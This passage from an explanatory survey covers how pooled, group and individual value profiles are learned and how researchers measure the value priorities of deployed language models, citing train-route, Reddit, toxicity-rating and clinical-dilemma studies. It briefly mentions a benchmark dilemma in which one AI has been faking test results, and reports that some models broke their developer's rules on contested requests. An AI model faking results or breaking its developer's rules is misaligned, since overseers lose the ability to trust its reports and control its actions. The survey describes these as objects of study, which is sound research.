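A pooled profile can also give extra protection to people who are far from the majority. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe an earlier method by Lera-Leri and colleagues that looks for the profile closest to everyone's own. A setting called *p* controls how much large distances count. Suppose that nine people give honesty a weight of 0.7 and one person gives it 0.3:

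- At *p* = 1, the method minimises the total distance and chooses 0.7, so the one dissenter has no influence.
- At *p* = 2, it minimises the total squared distance and chooses the average, 0.66.
- At *p* = ∞, it minimises the largest distance and chooses 0.5, so the dissenter counts as much as the other nine together.

Lera-Leri and colleagues use "utilitarian" for *p* = 1, which gives the median in this example, while the heart transplant paper uses it for the average. A developer who asks for a "utilitarian" profile could get either, and the difference matters a lot to a minority.

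Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tried both the egalitarian and utilitarian extremes on data from the Dutch energy survey. For judgements about which values each policy serves, no participant was very far from the pooled result under the egalitarian setting, but most were further from it than under the researchers' own method, which forms several agreements. The utilitarian setting produced the widest gap between the best- and worst-served participants.

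MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a similar principle to training chatbots. It learns a separate score for each group of people and then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. If one version of the chatbot scores 1.0 for 95% of people and 0.1 for the rest, while another scores 0.2 for everyone, the method picks the second, although its average score is 0.2 and the first version's is 0.955. The method also needs scores that are comparable between groups, since a group that gives low scores to everything will always look worst served.

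A less extreme rule, which *Intuitions of Compromise* calls the Nash product, is to multiply people's scores instead of adding them. If one option scores 9 for one person and 1 for another, and a second option scores 4 for both, adding favours the first (10 against 8) and multiplying favours the second (16 against 9).

### Whether to use one profile at all

The best argument for a single profile is that some decisions have to be shared. A municipality can't build large wind farms for some residents and leave the landscape untouched for others. People also benefit from a rule they can inspect and that treats similar cases alike. Pooling also cancels some individual mistakes, which is useful because participants in the kidney studies often changed their answers to hard cases.

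Borda count is particularly attractive for shared decisions because it often selects an option that most people can accept. Everyone ranked the tactful response to the novel first or second, while 49% ranked the blunt one last. Many people would consider the tactful response a better group decision than the majority's favourite.

But a compromise can also be poor. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people score option *a* at 10 and the rest score it at 0. Option *b* gets a 3 from 90% of people and a 1 from the rest, and everyone scores option *c* at 2. Borda count picks *b*, although 60% of people prefer *a* to both alternatives and its average score is 6, against 2.8 for *b*. Whether *b* is the right choice depends on how bad it is to give 40% of people an option they score at 0, which the comparisons can't measure.

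The case against a single profile is strongest when people don't need to share a decision. A chatbot helping one person write to her friend doesn't have to balance her priorities against those of other users. If it uses an average profile, it may serve her badly without serving anyone else better. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues add that a single consensus may represent nobody when people's priorities form separate clusters, and that some people may not want to join the consensus.

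*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to call a system aligned with human values without saying whose. A system can perform nearly perfectly and be open to inspection while serving one group at the expense of others. LaCroix therefore sees alignment as partly a question of governance, meaning who sets a system's goals and how the people it affects can challenge those goals. Feffer and colleagues similarly want people with conflicting values to have a chance to discuss their differences, because no formula for combining weights can do that for them.

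Developers who keep each person's profile can use it alone for that person's private decisions and pool it with others for shared ones, under a rule the group has agreed on. They can't do both if they store only the average, because they can't recover the individual profiles from it.

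## Fitting one profile, several profiles or a profile for each person

A single profile fits a group well only when its members have similar priorities. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues measured how well one profile fits train travellers in Switzerland by comparing it with sets of up to twelve profiles.

### Sorting travellers into groups

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used data from a survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and headway (the time between trains). They assumed that three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

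If we knew which travellers belonged together, we could fit weights to each group, and if we knew each group's weights, we could place every traveller. At the start we know neither. The method, adapted from MaxMin-RLHF, therefore alternates between the two tasks:

1. Guess a set of weights for each group.
2. Put each traveller in the group whose weights best reproduce her choices.
3. Adjust each group's weights to fit its members' choices better.
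4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose one group starts with all its weight on comfort and another with all its weight on cost. A traveller who took the cheaper route on seven of nine trips, and the more comfortable route on four, joins the cost group. If she took a much faster train on the other two trips, refitting raises that group's weight on time a little, and other travellers may join it in the next round.

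Because each round only improves on the last, the procedure can get stuck on a poor grouping. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore kept several candidate groupings and sometimes changed one at random, for example by adding or removing a group. They also favored profiles that differed from one another, so that the method wouldn't return near-duplicates.

| Profile | People | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
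|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 388 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 80.7% |
| Comfort group | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time group | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost group | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |
| All three groups | 388 | – | – | – | 84.5% |

Averaged over ten runs, one profile reproduced about 7.3 of a traveller's nine choices and three profiles reproduced 7.6, which is one more correct choice for every three travellers.

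The method doesn't show how many groups there really are, because it always used the maximum number allowed. To choose a number, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divided the share of choices on which the two most similar profiles disagree by the share of choices that the profiles fail to reproduce. This ratio was highest for two profiles, but the researchers preferred three because two reproduced only 81.5% of the choices, hardly more than a single profile did.

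### Whether the groups are real

Some of the gain from three profiles may not reflect real differences in travellers' priorities. Extra profiles improve the fit to the choices used to form the groups even when everyone has the same priorities, and the researchers describe no test on other choices. If every traveller had the comfort profile and departed from it at random a fifth of the time, I roughly estimate that putting each of them in the group that fit best would still add a little over one percentage point, out of the 3.8 that the study found.

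The travellers' reasons for travelling, which the method never used, are better evidence that the groups are real. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but about 9% of the whole sample, so roughly 20 of the 37 business travellers were in the time group. The evidence that shoppers prefer cheap routes is weaker. Shoppers made up 16% of the cost group, twice their share of the sample, but that is only about six people, and most shoppers were in the comfort group.

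The link to business travel also makes it unclear whether the profiles describe a person's lasting priorities or the demands of a particular trip. Someone whose employer pays for the ticket has little reason to save money, but might choose the cheap train at the weekend. Each traveller gave only one purpose, so the study can't separate the two explanations. People in the cost group also had lower incomes and were less likely to have a car, so their weights may show what they can afford as much as what they value.

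### What the values mean in the train study

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues defined the three values from the features of the routes, without asking the travellers what they understood by comfort. A faster route was more time-efficient, a cheaper one was more cost-efficient, and a route with both fewer changes and a shorter headway was more comfortable. The learned groundings matched these definitions perfectly, but this doesn't show that the travellers would have agreed with the definitions.

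In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains. The definition of comfort didn't cover these cases, so the model could be fitted to rank the two routes in whatever way best predicted the choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this freedom is why the single profile put all its weight on comfort. "Comfort" in that profile may therefore include other things that make people choose a route, so the result doesn't show that Swiss travellers are indifferent to time or money.

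Two further experiments suggest that forcing the groundings to match the definitions reduced accuracy more than using a single profile did. When the researchers removed this requirement, one profile reproduced 89.5% of the choices, more than the three strict profiles did. Its weights were also more believable, at 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. But its grounding of time efficiency agreed with the actual travel times in only 64% of comparisons, so the names of the values no longer meant much.

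In the other experiment, they dropped the values and trained a network to give each route a single score, the same for all travellers. It reproduced 96.4% of the choices. Some of this is probably memorisation, since people are unlikely to be that consistent when choosing between routes they find almost equally good, and a flexible network can learn individual answers. Even so, one profile may fit poorly because a weighted sum of three values is a bad description of what people have in common, rather than because they disagree.

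The method also assumes that everyone shares one grounding. If one traveller thinks comfort means not changing trains and another thinks it means never waiting long, the method may put them in different groups even if both care only about comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that a shared grounding may not exist in multicultural societies.

### Groups of agents that act over time

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method from single choices to sequences of actions. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters, who had five different priority profiles among them, and on 28 simulated drivers, who had fourteen. The firefighters again weigh professionalism against saving lives, and the drivers weigh reaching their destination against safety and comfort.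 Each agent compares pairs of action sequences and indicates which sequence it prefers overall and which better serves each value.

The 2025 method reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' preferences on new comparisons. But agents trained on the rewards it learned behaved incompetently. They scored 0 on a measure of how good and varied their behaviours were, while agents trained on the true rewards scored 40.5. A learned reward can rank recorded sequences well and still be badly wrong about situations the recordings don't cover, and an agent seeking high rewards may end up in those situations.

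During training, the new version repeatedly has the simulated firefighters compare the results of the partly trained agent's actions, then updates the groups, groundings and weights. This raised the share of preferences reproduced to 96.8% and the behaviour score to 39.0. For the drivers, four to six profiles reproduced 90.8% of the preferences, although the drivers had fourteen. A few profiles can therefore represent a more varied population fairly well, at least when everyone has the same grounding, as these simulated agents did.

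These gains took much more data than the train survey collected. Before the extra questions began, each simulated agent had supplied 100 comparisons of its overall preferences and another 100 for each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

### Predicting one person from her past trade-offs

*Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (Lee and Goldwasser, 2025) studied the eight most active commenters on the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each had already made between 1,782 and 2,857 judgements, which the researchers sorted into "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

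Their system, SOLAR, uses language models to describe the values that conflict in a situation and the side the commenter took. For example, a comment about a man who asks his girlfriend to leave the flat for poker night might favour personal freedom over a partner's emotional needs. The researchers grouped these descriptions into 111 broader values. For a new situation, SOLAR looks for five past cases in which the commenter faced similar value conflicts, and GPT-4o uses them to predict the commenter's judgement.

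Searching by values can find useful cases that look different from the original situation. If the original is a quarrel about paying for a daughter's wedding, a search for similar situations will mostly return other weddings, while a search by values could also return quarrels about money or social appearances.

Lee and Goldwasser compared SOLAR with simpler ways of choosing the examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores, which count both kinds of judgement equally. A situation is controversial if fewer than 70% of the forum's commenters agreed about it.

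| What the model learns from | All situations | Controversial situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Random comments by the same person | 75.0 | 55.4 |
| The person's comments on similar situations | 76.8 | 55.7 |
| The same, including cases she judged differently | 77.4 | 57.5 |
| Cases chosen with Schwartz's ten values | 75.8 | 55.0 |
| Cases chosen by value trade-offs (SOLAR) | 78.1 | 60.6 |
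| RoBERTa trained on the person's judgements | 70.5 | 60.0 |

GPT-4o does quite well even with comments from strangers, probably because most people agree about many of the situations. SOLAR scores about 6 points higher, but only 0.6 of those points come from using value trade-offs instead of the best ordinary search for similar situations. With roughly 5,600 test judgements, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

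SOLAR's advantage over ordinary search is larger, at 3.2 points, on controversial situations, where it matters most who is judging. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on each person's judgements without information about values, came within 0.7 points of SOLAR on those situations. For the two commenters who hardly ever judged anyone to be in the wrong, SOLAR did slightly worse across all situations than using random comments by the same person (73.1 against 73.3).

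Schwartz's ten values predicted a person's judgments less well than the person's own comments on similar situations did. Lee and Goldwasser suggest that the ten values are too abstract to capture how people judge everyday conflicts. In Li and colleagues' study of harmful requests, written value descriptions also left out information that helped with prediction, although a short profile is easier to read and correct.

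SOLAR's descriptions show differences between people that a single profile would hide. When respect for boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one commenter chose boundaries 90% of the time and another 45%. A third put personal freedom first in most conflicts, but not when it clashed with respect for authority. But a language model wrote these descriptions, and neither the commenters nor other people checked them, so the commenters may have judged the situations for other reasons.

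### Predicting value labels from other labels

In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which values a person would see in a text, rather than how they would judge a situation. Five computer science students labelled the same 50 motivations from the Dutch energy survey for sentiment, emotion, argument, topic and values. Their agreement on values was hardly better than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.014), so a consensus label would have represented them poorly.

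The researchers gave a language model a text and asked which values a particular student had marked. Without any information about the student, the model's average F1 was 0.217. It reached 0.351 with the best general approach, which added the student's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic labels for that text, plus her labels for nine similar texts, including the values she had marked in them. Examples with only one of the four other kinds of label brought no clear improvement.

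This is a big relative gain, but it would be hard to use in practice. The student has to label the new text for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic before the model can predict her value labels, and by then she could have marked the values herself. Dobrinoiu and colleagues don't test what happens when the model gets another student's labels, as Lee and Goldwasser did with strangers' comments, so some of the improvement could come from giving the model worked examples, whoever wrote them.

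The highest F1 for any student was 0.444, for the one who knew most about value theory, while another student's best was 0.302. Dobrinoiu and colleagues warn that personal models may work better for people whose answers follow a clear pattern, so the same system would serve those people better. Epstein and colleagues' personal model improved only slightly on a good consensus model, though it needed just 25 answers from each person.

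### Demographic groups as a shortcut

There is only weak evidence that a developer could guess a person's priorities from age, gender or ethnicity, and so avoid collecting so much personal data. Dobrinoiu and colleagues cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), who found that adding annotators' demographics to a model did not significantly improve its predictions of their labels, and Jiang and colleagues (2024), who found that annotators' attitudes to the task predicted their labels better than demographics did.

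*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of how much demographic groups can differ. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They used a five-point scale to rate toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The study measures judgements of replies rather than Schwartz values.

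Ali and colleagues report that the odds of a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower among men than among women. For example, if 40% of women would call a reply toxic, about 35% of men would. The odds of a higher rating for emotional awareness were 44% higher among Black participants than among White participants, and 27% higher among conservatives than among liberals.

People within each group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A model that gave every woman the average woman's view would therefore misrepresent many women.

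Group differences can still affect a trained model. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models separately on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better of two replies. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised the score for emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

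But another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave all of these scores. Ali and colleagues checked it against two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement. That agreement doesn't show whether Black participants would also find less emotional awareness in the model trained on their ratings. The model may have learned what they consider emotionally aware and scored lower because GPT-4o-mini's scores reflect a different standard. Finding out whether a group's model serves that group better would require the group's members to rate its replies.

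### What happens to disagreement during training

Ali and colleagues also tested five ways of turning several people's toxicity ratings into training data. Each reply had about three raters on average, and they gave different ratings in roughly 85% of cases.

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average them and round to the nearest category | −0.229 |
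| Use the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use one rating at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that preserving it makes models safer. I have doubts about that explanation because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though an average also produces a single consensus label and hides who disagreed.

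A better explanation may be that majority voting discards usable ratings. If three people rate a reply 5, 4 and 2 for toxicity, no rating has a majority, but the average of 3.67 rounds to 4, which marks the reply as fairly toxic. Requiring full agreement discards even more, leaving only about 260 of the 1,761 replies. Keeping every rating also gives the model several examples for each reply, so some of its advantage may come from having more data. A fair test of the value of disagreement would give each method the same number of examples.

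The experiment also can't show whether people in the minority are better off. It measures how much toxicity falls as rated by GPT-4o-mini, and a model could score well on that measure while still producing the kind of text a minority of raters objected to.

Finer rating scales helped too. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 after the researchers merged them into three categories and 0.198 after they reduced them to "agree" and "disagree". The two-category version left out neutral ratings, so it also had less data. Still, collecting finer ratings takes little extra effort, and researchers can merge the categories later.

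Adding emotional awareness ratings to the toxicity training data made models reduce toxicity less, without clearly improving emotional awareness further. Models trained only on toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.243, while those trained on both reduced it by 0.159. Emotional awareness improved by similar amounts either way (0.068 and 0.084, a difference that wasn't statistically significant).

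### Data, privacy and stereotyping

Using group profiles requires fewer answers from a new person than fitting an individual profile, because the answers only have to identify the right group. In the train study, the two most similar profiles differed on 43% of the choices, so about four of a traveller's nine answers helped tell them apart. That is enough for a first guess, but one or two careless answers could put her in the wrong group. Fitting separate weights for her from nine answers would be riskier still.

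Individual profiles also create a greater privacy risk. Lee and Goldwasser removed the names of the eight commenters, but their method could produce a similar list of trade-offs for anyone who posts a lot, without asking them anything. The list could reveal how someone feels about family, money or authority, even though they may never have meant to publish such a profile. Storing only a person's group number reveals less, provided the system deletes the answers used to choose the group.

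Groups, on the other hand, make stereotyping easier. Since members of the cost group tended to have lower incomes, a travel app might assign that profile to anyone who seems poor and show them slow, cheap trains first. If these users mostly chose from what they saw, their choices would appear to confirm the profile, and the app might never detect that some of them would have paid more for a faster train. Users could correct the profile if the app occasionally offered routes that the profile ranks low, or if it let them see and change their own weights.

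## Value priorities observed in deployed language models

Most chatbots have no record of the value priorities of the person they are advising. When someone asks whether to turn down a promotion or confront a friend, the answer still favours some values over others. Researchers infer a model's value priorities from many such answers, even though nobody gave the model an explicit ranking.

### Ranking values by how often they win

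The basic method is to give a model dilemmas with two options, tag each option with the values it serves, and count the values tagged to the options the model chooses. *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024) used GPT-4 to write both the dilemmas and the tags, starting with actions from Social Chemistry 101, the corpus behind ValueNet. Given the action of eating food you don't like, GPT-4 wrote a dilemma about a dinner guest who dislikes a dish that a friend has put a lot of effort into. It then described how each choice could turn out badly, listed the people involved and named the values at stake for them. Eating the dish honours the friend's care, and refusing it expresses the guest's honesty.

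GPT-4 produced over 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They then sampled 80 dilemmas from each of 17 topics, for a total of 1,360.

A value's score is the number of times it was on the chosen side minus the number of times it was on the rejected side, divided by the total. GPT-4-turbo scored +9.4% on truthfulness and Mixtral-8x7B scored −9.7%, which means they took the truthful side about 55% and 45% of the time, a difference of only about 10 percentage points. All six models in the study favoured self-expression over economic and physical security.

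### What the tags assume

The score gives every tag on the chosen option equal credit. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from the dataset in which Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. The tags for disclosing it are honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and the tags for keeping quiet are self, independence and privacy. A model that picks disclosure gains a point for each of the six values, even if only honesty affected its choice. When values nearly always appear together, a model's choices can't show which of them it prioritizes.

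The tags also reflect GPT-4's interpretation of each dilemma, and Chiu and colleagues did little to check it against people's interpretations. They took 30 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, found the three closest dilemmas for each, and judged about half of those dilemmas to be similar to the post. For five closely matched posts, about 60% of the tagged values appeared in readers' comments. These checks suggest that the dilemmas are fairly realistic, but they don't show that people would give the options the same tags.

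### Privacy first, creativity last

A simple count of wins also doesn't account for which values each one competed against. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) addressed this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Beating a highly rated value raises a value's rating more than beating a low-rated one. Their instrument, LitmusValues, has 16 broad values drawn mainly from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models.

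Its 3,000 dilemmas are situations an AI system might face. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has been faking test results, but reporting it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and tagged the options with values. Two people then checked 150 dilemmas and gave an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the tagged values supported the options, though this check could overlook missing tags.

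The researchers tested more than 20 models. Every developer's flagship model ranked privacy first or second, while creativity, adaptability and learning were consistently near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For example, when a student's creative writing contained a hidden plea for help, only Gemini and DeepSeek, of these four, chose to alert a human.

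The models' stated priorities were very different from those revealed by their choices. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy fourteenth when asked to choose between named values, but first in the revealed order. The rank correlations between the stated and revealed orders were −0.115 and −0.318. With only 16 values, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the two orders look unrelated rather than reversed.

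But the revealed order may not show how the models prioritize the values themselves. Options tagged with creativity involved seeking power 2.89 times as often as other options did. A model that had learned to avoid seeking power would therefore reject many creative options, and creativity would rank low even if the model had no tendency to reject creativity itself. Elo ratings can't correct for this because they account for the opposing values but not for what else each option involves.

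The order also depends on who is affected. Across ten models, privacy ranked 5.9 places higher on average when the value concerned a human than when it concerned another AI, while truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower.

Researchers can control which values conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses twelve pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, such as power and universalism.

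### Written answers instead of choices

People rarely ask a chatbot to pick option A or B. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on requests that put two values in conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

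The researchers drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had three language models write requests around them. They analysed over 300,000 of these requests. For each one, Claude 4 Opus described what answers would look like at every point on a scale from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), then placed answers from 12 models on that scale. The models disagreed substantially on over 70,000 requests.

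Claude models tended to put more emphasis on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. Claude 4 Opus identified the values that each model expressed more than the others did, so these results don't show how each model ranks its own values. Gemini could express more emotional depth than the other models and still put accuracy first. Claude 4 Opus was also judging models from its own family.

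One explanation the study gives for why models differ is that developers' written principles can conflict. OpenAI instructs its models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid helping with harm, but its document doesn't settle every case where a request could be innocent or dangerous. On requests where OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five broke the company's rules 9.7% of the time, according to a majority of three AI judges, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. The judges agreed only moderately on what the rules required (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42).

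### Growth over connection

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used real dilemmas from 5,728 posts in four Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and advice from men and from women. GPT-4o labeled each option in a dilemma with one main value, and the researchers sorted the resulting 2,288 values into four groups that roughly match the higher-order groups in Schwartz's theory. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's labels, and both accepted 92% of them.

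They then calculated a winning rate for each of the four values. If a model prefers growth to security in 55% of the dilemmas where the two conflict, to achievement in 50%, and to connection in 60%, its winning rate for growth is the average, 55%. Each comparison counts equally, however many dilemmas it covers.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash all ranked "Benevolence & Connection" last. They ranked "Exploration & Growth" clearly above it and also above "Security & Stability", but not significantly above "Achievement & Impact". The order shifted somewhat with the subject. The models favored security more often, and growth less often, for the women's advice forum than for the careers forum.

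This seems to reverse the human order that Schwartz and Bardi found, in which benevolence comes first. Chen and colleagues worry that advice from these models could push many people towards independence at the expense of their relationships. But they don't compare the models' choices with people's on the same posts. People tend to ask strangers about a friendship when it is going badly, so the option tagged with connection may often mean staying with someone who treats them poorly. Human advisers might also recommend leaving, without caring any less about friendship in general.

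### Fifty clinical dilemmas

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) compare language models with doctors by giving both the same dilemmas. Their instrument, ValuePrism, is unrelated to Sorensen and colleagues' dataset of the same name.

The clinical study uses four values from medical ethics:

- autonomy, or respecting the patient's wishes
- beneficence, or acting in the patient's best interest
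- nonmaleficence, or avoiding foreseeable harm
- justice, or treating people fairly

One case concerns a baby born at 25 weeks with severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. The parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion. The choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care.

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones and tagged each option as promoting, violating or not affecting each value. Automatic checks removed cases in which one option was clearly better. Two physicians then reviewed each draft, the second without seeing the first one's verdict. Physicians rejected 60 of 110 drafts, often because the decision actually depended on medical evidence. They kept the other 50, after rewriting parts of 24 and changing the tags in 18.

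Twenty-five US physicians answered all 50 cases once, without seeing the tags. Twelve language models answered each case ten times.

To estimate priorities, Chandak and colleagues coded the tags as +1, −1 and 0, subtracted one option's tags from the other's, and fitted a weight for each value with the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose that holding a psychiatric patient against his will promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice, while discharging him does the reverse. Subtracting the discharge's tags from the hold's gives +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice. If the weights are 0.5 for beneficence, 0.3 for nonmaleficence, 0.2 for autonomy and 0.1 for justice, the hold scores 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 1 point more than the discharge, and the probability of recommending the hold is 73%.

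The researchers convert the weights into shares by dividing them by 0.262, exponentiating the results and scaling them to add up to 100%. The weights in the example become 50%, 23%, 16% and 11%. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. Dividing by 1 instead would give 31%, 25%, 23% and 21%, so the shares are more useful for comparing profiles than as absolute amounts.

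| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

### Firm answers where physicians divide

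The physicians often disagreed. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.244. The models rarely changed their answers. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

The instruction to choose doesn't explain this consistency. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction for the ten models they could still test, about 99% of the answers recommended one of the options anyway, usually after discussing values on both sides. Rewording the cases changed few recommendations, and reversing a value-laden detail, such as which treatment the patient wanted, changed only 23%.

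A model can answer a dilemma firmly without having a clear priority between the values involved. *CLASH* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gave models 345 high-stakes dilemmas written by people, along with descriptions of characters who had to judge them. Some characters held the two conflicting values equally strongly, so the right answer to whether they would accept an action was "ambiguous". GPT-5 gave that answer only 24% of the time, less often than random guessing among the three options would, and Claude 4 Sonnet gave it 51% of the time. When a character leaned towards one side, both models were right about 95% of the time. Models may therefore pick a side where a person would see a tie, and the dilemma method then counts each of those answers as a win for that side's values.

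### How close the models are to physicians

Chandak and colleagues measured how far each model's profile was from the pooled physicians' profile, and compared that distance with how far individual physicians were from their colleagues. Eight of the 12 models were no further away than 95% of the physicians. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro.

This can be true even though the models are so much more consistent, because consistency describes how one model answers the same case repeatedly, while the physicians' disagreement is between 25 people who each answered once. Any one physician might also have given the same answer ten times, so a model can resemble a single physician with firm opinions. The 12 models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, with no significant difference in the average distance between profiles.

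However, "within the physicians' range" describes only how far a model is from the pooled profile, not in which direction. Some physicians gave autonomy more than the pooled share of 43.7% and others gave it less, but all 12 models gave it less. Six models gave autonomy a smaller share than any of the 25 physicians did, and 17 physicians gave it a larger share than every model. Patients who moved from this panel to these models would mostly get advice that gave less weight to their own wishes, whichever model they used.

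The range may also be too wide, because single answers to hard cases partly reflect chance, as the kidney studies found, and this spreads out the physicians' profiles. In an alternative analysis that pulled uncertain profiles towards the group's average, the same four models were almost certainly outside the range, and four more, including Claude Opus 4.5, each had at least an 88% probability of being outside it. Gemini 3 Pro was close to the physicians in both analyses.

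The models' measured priorities also depend on the tags. Eight physicians who had helped build the benchmark tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and pairs of them agreed on 59% of the labels. With the new tags, only 6 of the 12 models kept the same top value, and only 2 kept the same order of all four values. The ranking of models by their distance from the physicians changed much less. The study is therefore better evidence of which models resemble these physicians than of any model's exact priorities. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic medical centres, so they may not represent American doctors in general.

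### When one model advises many patients

Suppose a case divides physicians 55 to 45. If 1,000 patients each see a different physician, about 550 will get one recommendation and 450 the other, but if they all ask the same model, nearly all will get the same one. Patients would then rarely get the advice that 45% of physicians would give, even if the model's profile is well within the physicians' range.

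A second opinion from the same model would also be less informative than one from another physician. Two physicians chosen at random would disagree about this case half the time, and their disagreement would alert the patient that the decision depends on values. Asking the model again would almost always produce the same answer, which the patient might mistake for confirmation.

Varying the model's answers to match the physicians' wouldn't solve the problem, because a patient who cares most about staying at home shouldn't get aggressive treatment as the result of a random draw. Variation among doctors is useful when patients can look for one who shares their priorities, or when it prompts a discussion of what they want. A model could serve the same purpose by asking about the patient's priorities and explaining which recommendation follows from them.

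It isn't clear how well models can follow instructions to favour one value over another. In the DailyDilemmas study, Chiu, Jiang and Choi instructed GPT-4-turbo to favour either privacy or openness, and both instructions made it choose privacy more often. That model is old, and Chandak and colleagues leave the question open for newer ones. They also suggest consulting several models with different profiles, but point out that choosing the models and deciding how to combine their answers also involve values.

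When many people consult the same model, a new version can also change the advice for all of them at once. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its share for autonomy was 12.0%, about twice GPT-5.2's and just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in 6 of the 50 cases.

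## How well learned values hold in new situations

Chandak and colleagues tested each model on the same 50 cases, but an agent that weighs values for someone will mostly face situations nobody has tested. What it has learned may have to carry over in four ways:

- to new items of the same kind, such as another one-sentence scenario
- to other kinds of text, such as arguments or online comments
- to other populations, whose members may read or rank values differently
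- from judging to acting, when a model has to choose what to do instead of saying what matters

Suppose an agent has learned from a user's messages to friends that she puts honesty before kindness, and then she praises a colleague's weak report. There are three possible explanations, and better labels would fix only the first. The agent may have misread the situation, for example because the colleague had asked only about the layout, which was good. The user's priorities may be unstable, so that she would have criticised the report on another day. Or her priorities may depend on context, with kindness coming first whenever she is at work.

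### Clear-cut moral judgements

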